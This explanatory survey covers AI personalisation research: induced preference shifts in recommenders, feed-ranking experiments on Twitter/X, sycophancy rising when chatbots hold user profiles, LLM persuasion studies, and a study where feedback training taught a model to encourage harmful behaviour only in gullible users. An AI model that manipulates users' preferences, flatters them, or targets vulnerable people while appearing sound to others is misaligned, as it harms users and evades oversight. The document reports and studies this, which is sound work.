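Suppose a wrong triage setting would do Paula 10 points of harm, and asking her a question would do 1 point by taking her time and attention. If the assistant is 50% sure of the right setting, guessing does 5 points of harm on average, so it should ask. If it is 95% sure, guessing does only 0.5 points on average, so it should go ahead without asking. An assistant that asked about each of 100 emails a day would be useless, but one question about a setting can cover thousands of later messages.

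Yang and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had two other models grade the responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities. Every model scored lowest on asking useful questions. In cases like Paula's, where behaviour goes back and forth, the average score was about 3.5 for staying faithful to the memories but below 0.7 for asking useful questions. The models could recount what the user had done, but they didn't treat it as a sign that their own advice might be wrong.

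Yang and colleagues designed the test to favour caution. They wrote every request so that the memories wouldn't settle it, and the grading directly rewards asking questions, so the test can't show how often real users would benefit from being asked. Instead of always asking, they propose that a model first choose among six actions: commit to an answer, give advice that depends on the circumstances, ask, check a source, wait, or try something reversible. With this procedure, Claude Sonnet 5 chose a reversible trial in 68% of the back-and-forth cases. For Paula, that could mean a month of light monitoring that she can cancel.

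HorizonBench allows none of these options, because the model has to pick one of five finished replies. A real assistant could ask Mei Ling whether she wants a plan or a story.

### When the system changes what the user wants

Mei Ling's preferences changed because of events in her life, but an assistant can also change a user's preferences, which is called an induced preference shift. Suppose an assistant alerts the colleague to every draft on Thursday. At first this annoys her, but after a few months she gets used to it, starts reading drafts at once, and comes to prefer the alerts. In the logs, the assistant would appear to predict her wishes well, even though she would have objected to the process at the start.

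This goes further than the loop in Priority Inbox, where a message's position changed what people opened but not necessarily what they wanted. Here her preference has changed, so asking her today would confirm that the assistant is right.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem formally. An ordinary reward model has one function R that scores what happens at each step. They replace it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ stands for everything about the person that affects her judgment, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each action a changes the situation s, and it can change θ as well. The total score over H steps is

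U = Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The formula is incomplete until someone decides which θ to use at each step. The choice matters only if different versions of the person would want the system to behave differently, in which case it determines what counts as aligned.

Their example is a recommender that can show conspiracy content to a user named Bob. At the start, Bob rates each such item at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, and believers rate each item at +100. Suppose that a round without such content scores 0. Over three rounds, the totals are:

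| Which Bob judges | Conspiracy content in every round | None |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is in each round | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 | 0 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him, because the gains in later rounds soon outweigh the one bad round. If the change lowers satisfaction by c once and then raises it by g in every later round, it increases total satisfaction over H rounds when (H − 1) × g is greater than c. Carroll and colleagues prove a broader result for cases where there are two possible versions of the user and the user cannot return to the original. If the later version can be satisfied better on average than the original, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to bring about the change.

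### Which version of the user should judge?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

| Standard | Main defect |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Rewards making users easier to satisfy |
| The user at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The user at the start | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| The user as she would have become without the system | Rules out helping her to improve on that path |
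| The user at each moment, but with no influence allowed | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| The user now, ignoring all later effects | Still rewards influence that works at once |
| One version chosen as the right one | Somebody has to make the choice |
| All versions together, acting only if none is worse off than without the system | Often permits only inaction |

Several of these approaches resemble methods already in use. Recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time rely on the user's preferences at each moment. Standard RLHF comes close to relying on the user's preferences at the end, because people judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have affected them.

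If a developer trains a personal reward model once and then optimises a system for it, the system serves the preferences the user had at the time of training. It gains no reward by changing her later preferences, but it can still keep her from outgrowing the original ones. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought when the reward model is trained. The chatbot would go on encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Frequent retraining may not solve this, because a user whom the system has kept in the same state will express the same preferences again.

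Judging by the original preferences doesn't even prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, although the life wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him to become one. He then hates being a poet, but the assistant keeps him writing poetry because his earlier self would have approved.

Shortening the period over which the system plans has mixed effects. A system that optimizes only for the next click gains nothing from spending months changing someone's politics, but it does gain from clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait. Planning over a longer period lets the system account for lost trust, but also gives it time for slower kinds of influence.

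The last standard in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy passes only if every version of the user rates it at least as highly as having no system at all:

U_θ(policy) ≥ U_θ(no system), for every θ

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one version of the user without making another worse off. This permits some influence, such as teaching that the student values both before and after. But in Bob's case only inaction passes, because his original self objects to any conspiracy content. A single version of the user with extreme views can veto almost anything. The rule may suit a system that could do serious harm, but an inbox assistant that followed it might never reorder anything.

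Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no standard that is correct in every case, although people help each other acceptably without one. Their examples are very small and assume that the designer knows every version of the user. This strengthens the negative result, since more uncertainty would only make the choice harder. But such examples can't show how often real systems face this conflict.

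### Estimating and limiting the shift

Before releasing a system, a developer who can't settle the question could still measure how much it changes people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this on simulated users. They trained a network on records of what users had seen and chosen, so that it could predict how preferences would develop under a different recommender.

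They also needed a standard for acceptable change. They used two: the preferences a user had at the start, and the "natural" preferences she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Engagement is x · u, the chosen item's features weighted by the user's preferences, as in PReF. The penalised recommender maximises

Σ (xₜ · uₜ + xₜ · u₀ + xₜ · uₜᴺ)

Here uₜ stands for the user's preferences at time t, u₀ for her initial preferences, and uₜᴺ for the preferences she would have developed naturally. An item scores well only if it suits all three. The table shows the average totals for three recommenders.

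| Preferences used to judge | Maximises the next click | Maximises long-run engagement | Long-run, with the two extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender was clearly the best by the usual measure, but it had moved users towards preferences that were easier to serve. Judged by users' initial preferences, its recommendations had no value. The recommender that maximised the next click shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The extra terms prevented most of the shift, but engagement was about 30% lower than with the long-run recommender. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it would matter to a company that earns money from engagement.

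The simulation shows that the incentive can produce such behaviour, but not that existing services behave this way. Carroll and colleagues built the environment so that users with certain tastes were more predictable and therefore more profitable. They also assumed that users drift towards whatever is convenient to like. Real preferences change for many other reasons, and nobody can observe them directly to check the predictions.

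Random recommendations are also a questionable standard for natural change. Someone who sees random videos for a year isn't living as she would without a recommender, and her tastes might develop in ways she would regret. The standard is easier to define for email, because an inbox sorted by arrival time is a real alternative. A developer could give some users that inbox for a few months and compare their stated preferences with those of users who keep the ranked inbox.

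The penalty and most of the eight standards don't account for what people think about being changed. Many users would welcome an assistant that got them to read less outrage or answer their family sooner, and would resent one that made them check email at midnight. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that their formalism can't express such wishes directly. A system could ask about them in advance, as Paula's assistant should ask about triage. But Bob would refuse before he saw the conspiracy content and agree afterwards, so the developer would still have to decide which answer to respect.

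## Ranking posts on Twitter: filter bubbles and what users say they want

In simulations, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues found that a recommender built to maximise engagement moved users away from what they originally wanted. Both researchers also worked with Milli and colleagues on *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), in which Twitter users judged the posts that the service had picked for them.

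Twitter, now called X, carries far more posts than anyone could read, so its ranking largely determines what a user sees. Many people fear that such rankings create filter bubbles, where a system narrows what a person sees by selecting content based on their past choices or views. They also fear that this narrowing changes people's opinions, but that claim needs separate evidence.

### How users judged the two timelines

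Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by how likely the user was to engage with them. In April 2023 it predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Users could switch to a chronological timeline, which showed the latest posts from the accounts they followed.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline and covered the screen so the person couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Each participant then judged all of the roughly 20 tweets in random order.

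For every tweet, participants rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also rated how far left or right it leaned, and said whether the author was hostile to a political group and whether reading it made them feel better or worse about each side. Each participant judged both timelines, so a habit of giving high or low ratings couldn't explain a difference between the timelines.

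The table shows how the ranked timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would put the average ranked tweet above 68% of the chronological ones, and a difference of 0.06 would put it above 52%.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
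| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wants more tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants more tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users judged the ranking barely better than no ranking, and worse than no ranking for political tweets. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked timeline. The preferences users revealed through their behavior therefore differed from the ones they stated, much as Gmail users opened a lot of mail that they wouldn't have called important.

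The stated preferences may not be the better guide. People who answer questions about each tweet think harder than people who scroll, and some may not have wanted to admit that they enjoy angry politics. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey from 2020. But the results on anger and hostility don't depend only on participants' impressions, since GPT-4's separate labels for the tweets showed the same pattern.

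### A third timeline, built from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues then worked out what each user's timeline would have looked like if tweets had been ranked by that user's answers. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new timeline, with ties broken at random.

This timeline was less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, with less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. However, nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Compared with Twitter's timeline, it didn't significantly change how readers felt about either side.

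Ranking posts by people's stated preferences can narrow their political exposure more than ranking by their clicks. Milli and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Agan and colleagues, which found that ranking by stated preferences on Facebook reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. The results may differ because people see a preference for their own race as a bias they should resist, but see a preference for their own political side as reasonable.

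Another explanation is that the ratings don't record users' reasons. If a Democrat rejects an insulting tweet by a Republican, she may dislike the insult, the politics or both. The pool of 20 tweets made these reasons hard to tell apart, because Twitter's algorithm had chosen half of them and civil tweets from the other side may have been rare. A platform could choose from many more posts.

Breaking ties in favor of non-hostile tweets avoided much of the problem. Ties were common because there were only three possible scores. Suppose a user wants six of her 20 tweets, rejects six and is indifferent to eight. A ten-tweet timeline then includes the six she wants and four of the other eight. If three of those eight are hostile to a political group, choosing at random will include 1.5 hostile tweets on average, while choosing the non-hostile ones first will include none. When Milli and colleagues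 broke ties this way, hostility fell sharply and users did not get more content from their own side.

These results probably overstate how well a real service would do. Milli and colleagues selected tweets using answers users had already given about them, but a service would have to predict the answers for new posts. The selection method also partly explains why the third timeline was calmer, since people are likely to reject tweets that have just made them angry.

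### Does a different feed change people's opinions?

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested two changes to people's feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced how much people on Facebook saw from like-minded sources. Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one and surveyed people for up to three months. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes, according to *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024).

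Piccardi and colleagues suspected that a post's content matters more than which side it comes from. In the summer of 2024 they tested this on 1,256 X users, without the company's help. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes made up about 11% of the feed.

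After three days without changes, the extension altered two groups' feeds for a week. It moved the hostile posts far down one group's feeds, which reduced exposure by 91%, and added more such posts to the other group's feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Two control groups kept their usual feeds. Nearly three quarters of all participants noticed no effect on their experience.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In the survey the day after the experiment, those who had seen less hostility were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees cooler than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Northeastern University reports that version's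 effects as about two degrees in each direction.

Piccardi and colleagues compare this change to about three years of growing hostility between American parties. The comparison makes a small effect sound large, and whether it lasted beyond the next day is unknown. Anger and sadness also changed by 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people were using X, but the final survey found no significant difference in emotions. Time spent on X and the rate of reposts didn't change significantly, which is encouraging for platforms.

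Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own algorithm in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About three quarters were already using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions more conservative. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize Republican policy issues such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, even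 though about three times as many people took part in that part of the experiment.

| Change to the feed | Length | Feelings towards the other party | Other political opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram: chronological feed | Up to 3 months | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| X: hostile posts moved down | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer | Not reported |
| X: hostile posts added | 7 days | 2.5 degrees cooler | Not reported |
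| X: algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | No detectable effect | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| X: algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

### Why the experiments disagree

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. After seven weeks with the algorithm, 11.7% of the people who switched it on followed at least one conservative account from the researchers' list, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. By then, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. A person who switches the algorithm off still follows the accounts it led her to follow, so her feed changes less than one might expect.

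This would also explain why Facebook and Instagram users didn't change their views when they got a chronological feed. It explains Nyhan and colleagues' result less well, because they reduced like-minded content directly. The result on X also has a rival explanation. People on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, so they may react to new content differently from other users. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other traits, but couldn't adjust for personality.

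The choice of outcome also matters, because people's feelings about the parties are old and firmly held, while opinions about a current investigation are easier to change in a few weeks. Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings about the parties, but they removed nearly all the most hostile posts from view. X's own algorithm changed the feed's political balance much less, raising the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%. The surveys also came at different times. Milli and colleagues asked people immediately after each tweet, when an effect should be largest.

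None of these experiments could measure how a ranking changes what people post. If angry posts reach more readers, users learn to write angrier ones, which also appear in chronological feeds. Changing the feeds of a few thousand people leaves that incentive and the resulting posts in place, so a null result doesn't show that ranking has no effect on public debate.

There is therefore better evidence that a ranking can change opinions than that filter bubbles do. X's algorithm showed Democrats more from the other side, raising the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4% to 9.3%. The shift in opinion appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, and it came from a conservative tilt that the algorithm applied to both groups. Personalisation played some part, since the algorithm promoted activists from each user's own side more strongly, but the experiment can't separate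 that effect from the effect of the general tilt.

### Chatbots that agree more when they have a user profile

A chatbot can narrow what a person reads within a single answer. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models agree with a user more when they have information about her. PRISM-X had found more flattery in models trained on people's ratings, but this study changed only the prompt, not the models' weights.

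For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, asking an average of 90 each. Jain and colleagues then gave five models ten stories of everyday conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". The stories came from a Reddit forum where readers had judged each writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong.

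Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a memory profile that a model had extracted from that history. The table gives the estimated changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | With chat history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
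| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user in about three in ten answers without a profile and roughly three in four with one. Because of how Jain and colleagues set up their regression, these estimates strictly apply only to students who were neither men nor liberal. They found no significant differences by gender or politics, but 38 people are too few to rule such differences out. The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of answers.

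The evidence suggests that the models had not learned what each student wanted to hear. Agreement didn't increase with how accurately a model could describe the student's personality. Unrelated, machine-written conversations also raised agreement, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more influence than the facts about the student. A developer might therefore reduce the problem by rewording the instruction while keeping the profile.

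Of the two exceptions, GPT 5.1 shows that a model can use a person's history without becoming more agreeable, at least with this kind of profile. Llama 4 Scout's result is harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues suggest that the model may simply write poor profiles, and they had to leave out 38% of its chat histories because those histories made it produce nonsense. Newer models have since replaced all five, and companies' own memory systems may behave differently from the simple version in this study.

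Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained one policy that the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes, and students rated from 1 to 4 how well the explanation matched their views. Adding the chat history made no significant difference overall, but ratings were higher when the model had inferred the student's politics more accurately. When the inference was very accurate, ratings were 0.40 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT than when the model had inferred nothing.

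These effects are modest, but they are harder to notice than a slanted feed. A student who asks for one policy on immigration doesn't see the policy the model would have suggested to someone else.

Jain and colleagues suggest comparing an answer with one that the same model writes without the user's information. If the model judges the user to be wrong only when it lacks that information, the information has changed the verdict as well as the tone. This check requires a second answer each time, and it can't detect flattery that appears in both answers. GPT 4.1 Mini sided with the user in 73% of cases before it had any information about them.

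### Feeds that users steer in plain language

Piccardi and colleagues' extension contains most of what a user would need to rank her own feed. A language model compared each post with a fixed definition of hostility, and the extension reordered the posts accordingly. A steerable feed would replace that definition with the user's own instruction, such as "Show me what both parties propose, but leave out the insults."

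Such an instruction separates the side a post comes from and its tone, which a yes-or-no rating mixes together. The user could therefore avoid the tilt that Milli and colleagues found. She could also ask for posts only from her own side, and a system that followed this request would give her a narrower feed than Twitter did. Milli and colleagues asked about single tweets, so their results don't show which instruction people would write.

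The extension also had practical limits. It delayed the first load of the feed by about three seconds, worked only in a desktop browser, and could demote only posts that X had already selected. To show hostile posts from outside a user's feed, Piccardi and colleagues had to take them from other participants' feeds. A platform could apply the instruction to all its posts, including thoughtful ones that an outside tool never receives.

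### Adding variety on purpose

A platform can also build variety into the ranking for everyone. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment with three feeds: one ranked by predicted engagement, one chronological, and one designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. The third feed demoted people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive conversation more likely. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

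This kind of variety limits how much a few loud accounts can dominate. Showing people more posts from the other party is a different and riskier idea. Earlier field experiments tried to reduce polarization, for example by adding posts from the other side, and Piccardi and colleagues note that some reduced it while others increased it. If the added posts are mostly insults, they may confirm the reader's worst impression of the people who wrote them.

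Either way, someone other than the user decides what counts as toxic or constructive. Milli and colleagues' variant, which uses hostility only to break ties, gives the developer less power because it never replaces a post the user wants with one she doesn't.

### The right to a feed without profiling

European law gives users a way to refuse personalized ranking. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The option doesn't have to be chronological. A list of the day's most popular posts, identical for everyone, would seem to qualify too.

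A right like this does little for users if the option is hard to find or keeps switching off. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over both problems in September 2025. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that Facebook and Instagram went back to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened the app or moved to another section. The District Court of Amsterdam ruled on 2 October 2025 that this violated Article 38 and Article 27(3), which requires platforms to make the choice directly and easily accessible. The court reasoned that moving between sections isn't a deliberate decision to return to profiling, and that making people choose again each time leads to "choice fatigue".

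The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) sets out the two orders. Meta had to keep a Dutch user's choice when she changed sections or closed the app, and it had to make the option easy to reach on several named pages, such as the Facebook homepage and the Reels video sections. The penalty was €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €5 million. Meta would have reached that limit after 50 days and could then have ignored the orders without paying more. On 10 March 2026 the appeal court doubled the limit to €10 million, or 100 days of non-compliance, although Bits of Freedom had asked for a limit of €100 million.

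The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Bits of Freedom's argument that the small downward arrow beside "For You" on Instagram was too obscure, finding that people commonly recognise the symbol as a menu. It also set aside the complaint that the feed without profiling lacked essential functions, because the group had attached no legal claim to it. A platform could therefore still discourage people from using that feed by making it worse. The EDPB (2025), the EU's data protection board, partly addresses this problem by telling platforms in its guidelines to present the options equally and not to nudge users towards profiling.

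Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, six days after an extended deadline, but about 4% of users still didn't have them in March. Checking compliance was difficult because Meta often shows different versions of the same screen to different groups. Testers couldn't tell whether an unfamiliar screen was an experiment, a bug or a violation, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). By August, Bits of Freedom believed that Meta was following all the orders, but the two were still discussing whether Meta had done so on time.

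The rulings don't settle what the DSA requires. Both came from fast-track proceedings about temporary measures, and they cover only Dutch users. Meta dropped its main objections shortly before the appeal hearing, but it still plans to contest the violation in full proceedings. It has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Fabbri points out that the European Commission, the main enforcer of the DSA against platforms as large as Meta's, hasn't yet issued its own interpretation of Article 27(3).

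A Dutch user who switches feeds today will see posts from the accounts she follows, some of which she may have found through Meta's ranking. If Facebook and Instagram work like X in this respect, leaving the ranked feed will help her less than never having used it would have. The law also doesn't entitle her to a ranking of her own. The colleague who reads drafts on Monday would gain nothing from a chronological inbox, because it would still show her the report on Thursday.

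Fabbri also asks whether people will use the option. Of the X users Gauthier and colleagues recruited in 2023, 24% were on the chronological feed, which X offered as a tab beside the algorithmic one. This group used X more often than the others and was more likely to use it for news, so the share could be lower on a platform people visit mainly for entertainment.

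## Debates with access to personal data: profiles used against the user

Facebook and Instagram use a user's profile to choose which of other people's posts to show her. A chatbot can write a new argument just for her, and whoever runs it may want to change her mind rather than serve her. The profile that helps an assistant suit its user could then also help a debate opponent persuade her.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people in the United States through Prolific to each debate one political or social question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Their opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received six details about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers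 instructed GPT-4 to use these details to make its arguments more convincing to that person.

### What the debates measured

Each debate followed the same steps:

1. The participant rated her agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5.
2. The website assigned her a side at random, whatever she believed, and gave her four minutes to make her case.
3. Each side had three minutes to answer the other and three more to conclude.
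4. The participant rated her agreement again and guessed whether her opponent was a human or an AI.

A move towards the opponent's side counted as persuasion. If a participant argued for uniforms and her agreement fell from 4 to 3, her opponent had gained one point.

The table compares three kinds of opponent with a human opponent who had no personal details about the participant. It shows the change in the odds that a participant would agree more with her opponent's side after the debate.

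| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% | +26.0 to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2 to +77.3% |
| Human with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2 to +23.0% |

Suppose 40 in 100 people would end above a given level of agreement after debating a human. Raising those odds of 40 to 60 by 81.2% gives about 55 in 100. Salvi and colleagues also report that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, which is 1.812 / (1 + 1.812).

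This comparison changes two things, because the opponent is a machine and also has the personal details. Isolating the effect of the details requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that result in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The details raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6% (P = 0.07), so they may have had no effect or more than doubled the odds.

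The larger figure, 81.2%, is the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data over a human without it, but some researchers still give it as the effect of personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, cites it as the advantage over a persuader without personal data.

The corrected article still concludes that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. That is doubtful, since neither gained significantly from having it. The human debaters also had to read the details and think of a use for them within the time limit.

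If the personal details did help, it is unclear how. GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with and without them, so Salvi and colleagues suspect that the details changed which issues it raised. For example, a debate about uniforms could focus on cost for one person and discipline for another.

### A study with 77,000 people

The experiment had only 150 debates against each version of GPT-4, too few to settle the matter. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in its final version in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants. Participants rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group had no such conversation.

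The models received personal data in three ways. Some had the participant's initial score and her explanation of it in the prompt. Others were fine-tuned on earlier conversations paired with the same kinds of information and nine demographic and political facts about each person. In the third version, a reward model used all of these data to choose the reply most likely to change the participant's mind.

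Averaged over the three methods, personal data added 0.43 points to the opinion change (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Other changes mattered more:

| Change to the persuader | Extra opinion change, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
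| A reward model that picks persuasive replies, with open models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The reward model in the fourth row picks one of at least 12 candidate replies, much as in PReF, but it predicts how persuasive a reply will be instead of how much the user will like it. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations. It raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o's.

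Models persuaded people mostly by making many checkable claims, and many of those claims were wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42% of the original change in opinion.

### How far the two studies conflict

The estimates are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with personal details moved people 0.36 points further than a human did, or 9% of the distance from 1 to 5. If the details account for the same share of that gain as they do of the odds, they added about 0.24 points, or 6% of the scale. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate of 0.43 points is less than half a percent of their scale.

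The two best estimates are far apart, but only the larger study's is precise. By the same rough conversion, a gain of 0.43 points in 100 would raise the odds in the debates by about 3%. That is inside the corrected interval, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

Hackenburg and colleagues' study rules this out only for its own task, however. Its participants discussed their own opinions for several turns, so even a model without a profile could soon respond to their views. Salvi and colleagues' participants argued an assigned side, which hid their views, and GPT-4 wrote only a sentence or two at each stage. A few facts about the person may help the model more in that setting.

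The kind of data may matter too. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) argues that personalisation needs richer characteristics than demographic ones, such as personality traits or moral values. Salvi and colleagues also expected stronger effects from such data. Hackenburg and colleagues' results weaken this argument without refuting it. The researchers didn't test personality, but they found that a person's own reasons for her opinion added little, even though these seem at least as useful to a persuader as her age.

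Related experiments in 2026 on other tasks also had mixed results. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals in two studies. Messages written for the recipient's demographic group raised more money than generic ones in only one of the studies, while messages written for the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both. A persuader with a false profile may therefore do worse than one with no profile, which would give some protection to users whose assistants have guessed wrongly about them.

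A persuader might gain more from knowing someone over time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a description of the user based on a long survey, and a third had neither. Repeated use affected how close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they found it more than personalisation did, but personalisation did change how people sought advice and shared information. The study didn't measure persuasion, and five days is short compared with years of stored chats.

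Models have become good persuaders in general. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Six months later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than experts. The AI's opponents included four world debating champions.

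### How training can single out susceptible users

In these experiments, researchers told the models to persuade people. But a model can also learn to manipulate users when its developer only wants them to be satisfied, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small Llama model in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by another language model.

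In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drugs, violence or theft. Most approved of sound advice. A minority, whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged them to give in. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else sound advice.

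An example with invented numbers shows why 2% is enough. Suppose 98% of users give +1 to sound advice and −1 to encouragement, and the other 2% do the reverse. A model that gives everyone sound advice scores 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, and one that encourages everyone scores −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it likes scores 1. Exploiting the minority adds only 0.04, but the reward has no penalty for it.

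Without information about the user, the model would do best by giving everyone sound advice. Harmful answers earn more reward when the model can tailor them to the person. Williams and colleagues note that feedback from paid annotators is safer, because a model usually has no information about the individual annotator and can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share. They expect separate adapters for each user to make the problem worse. A personal reward model trained on feedback from a user who rewards bad advice would have the same fault.

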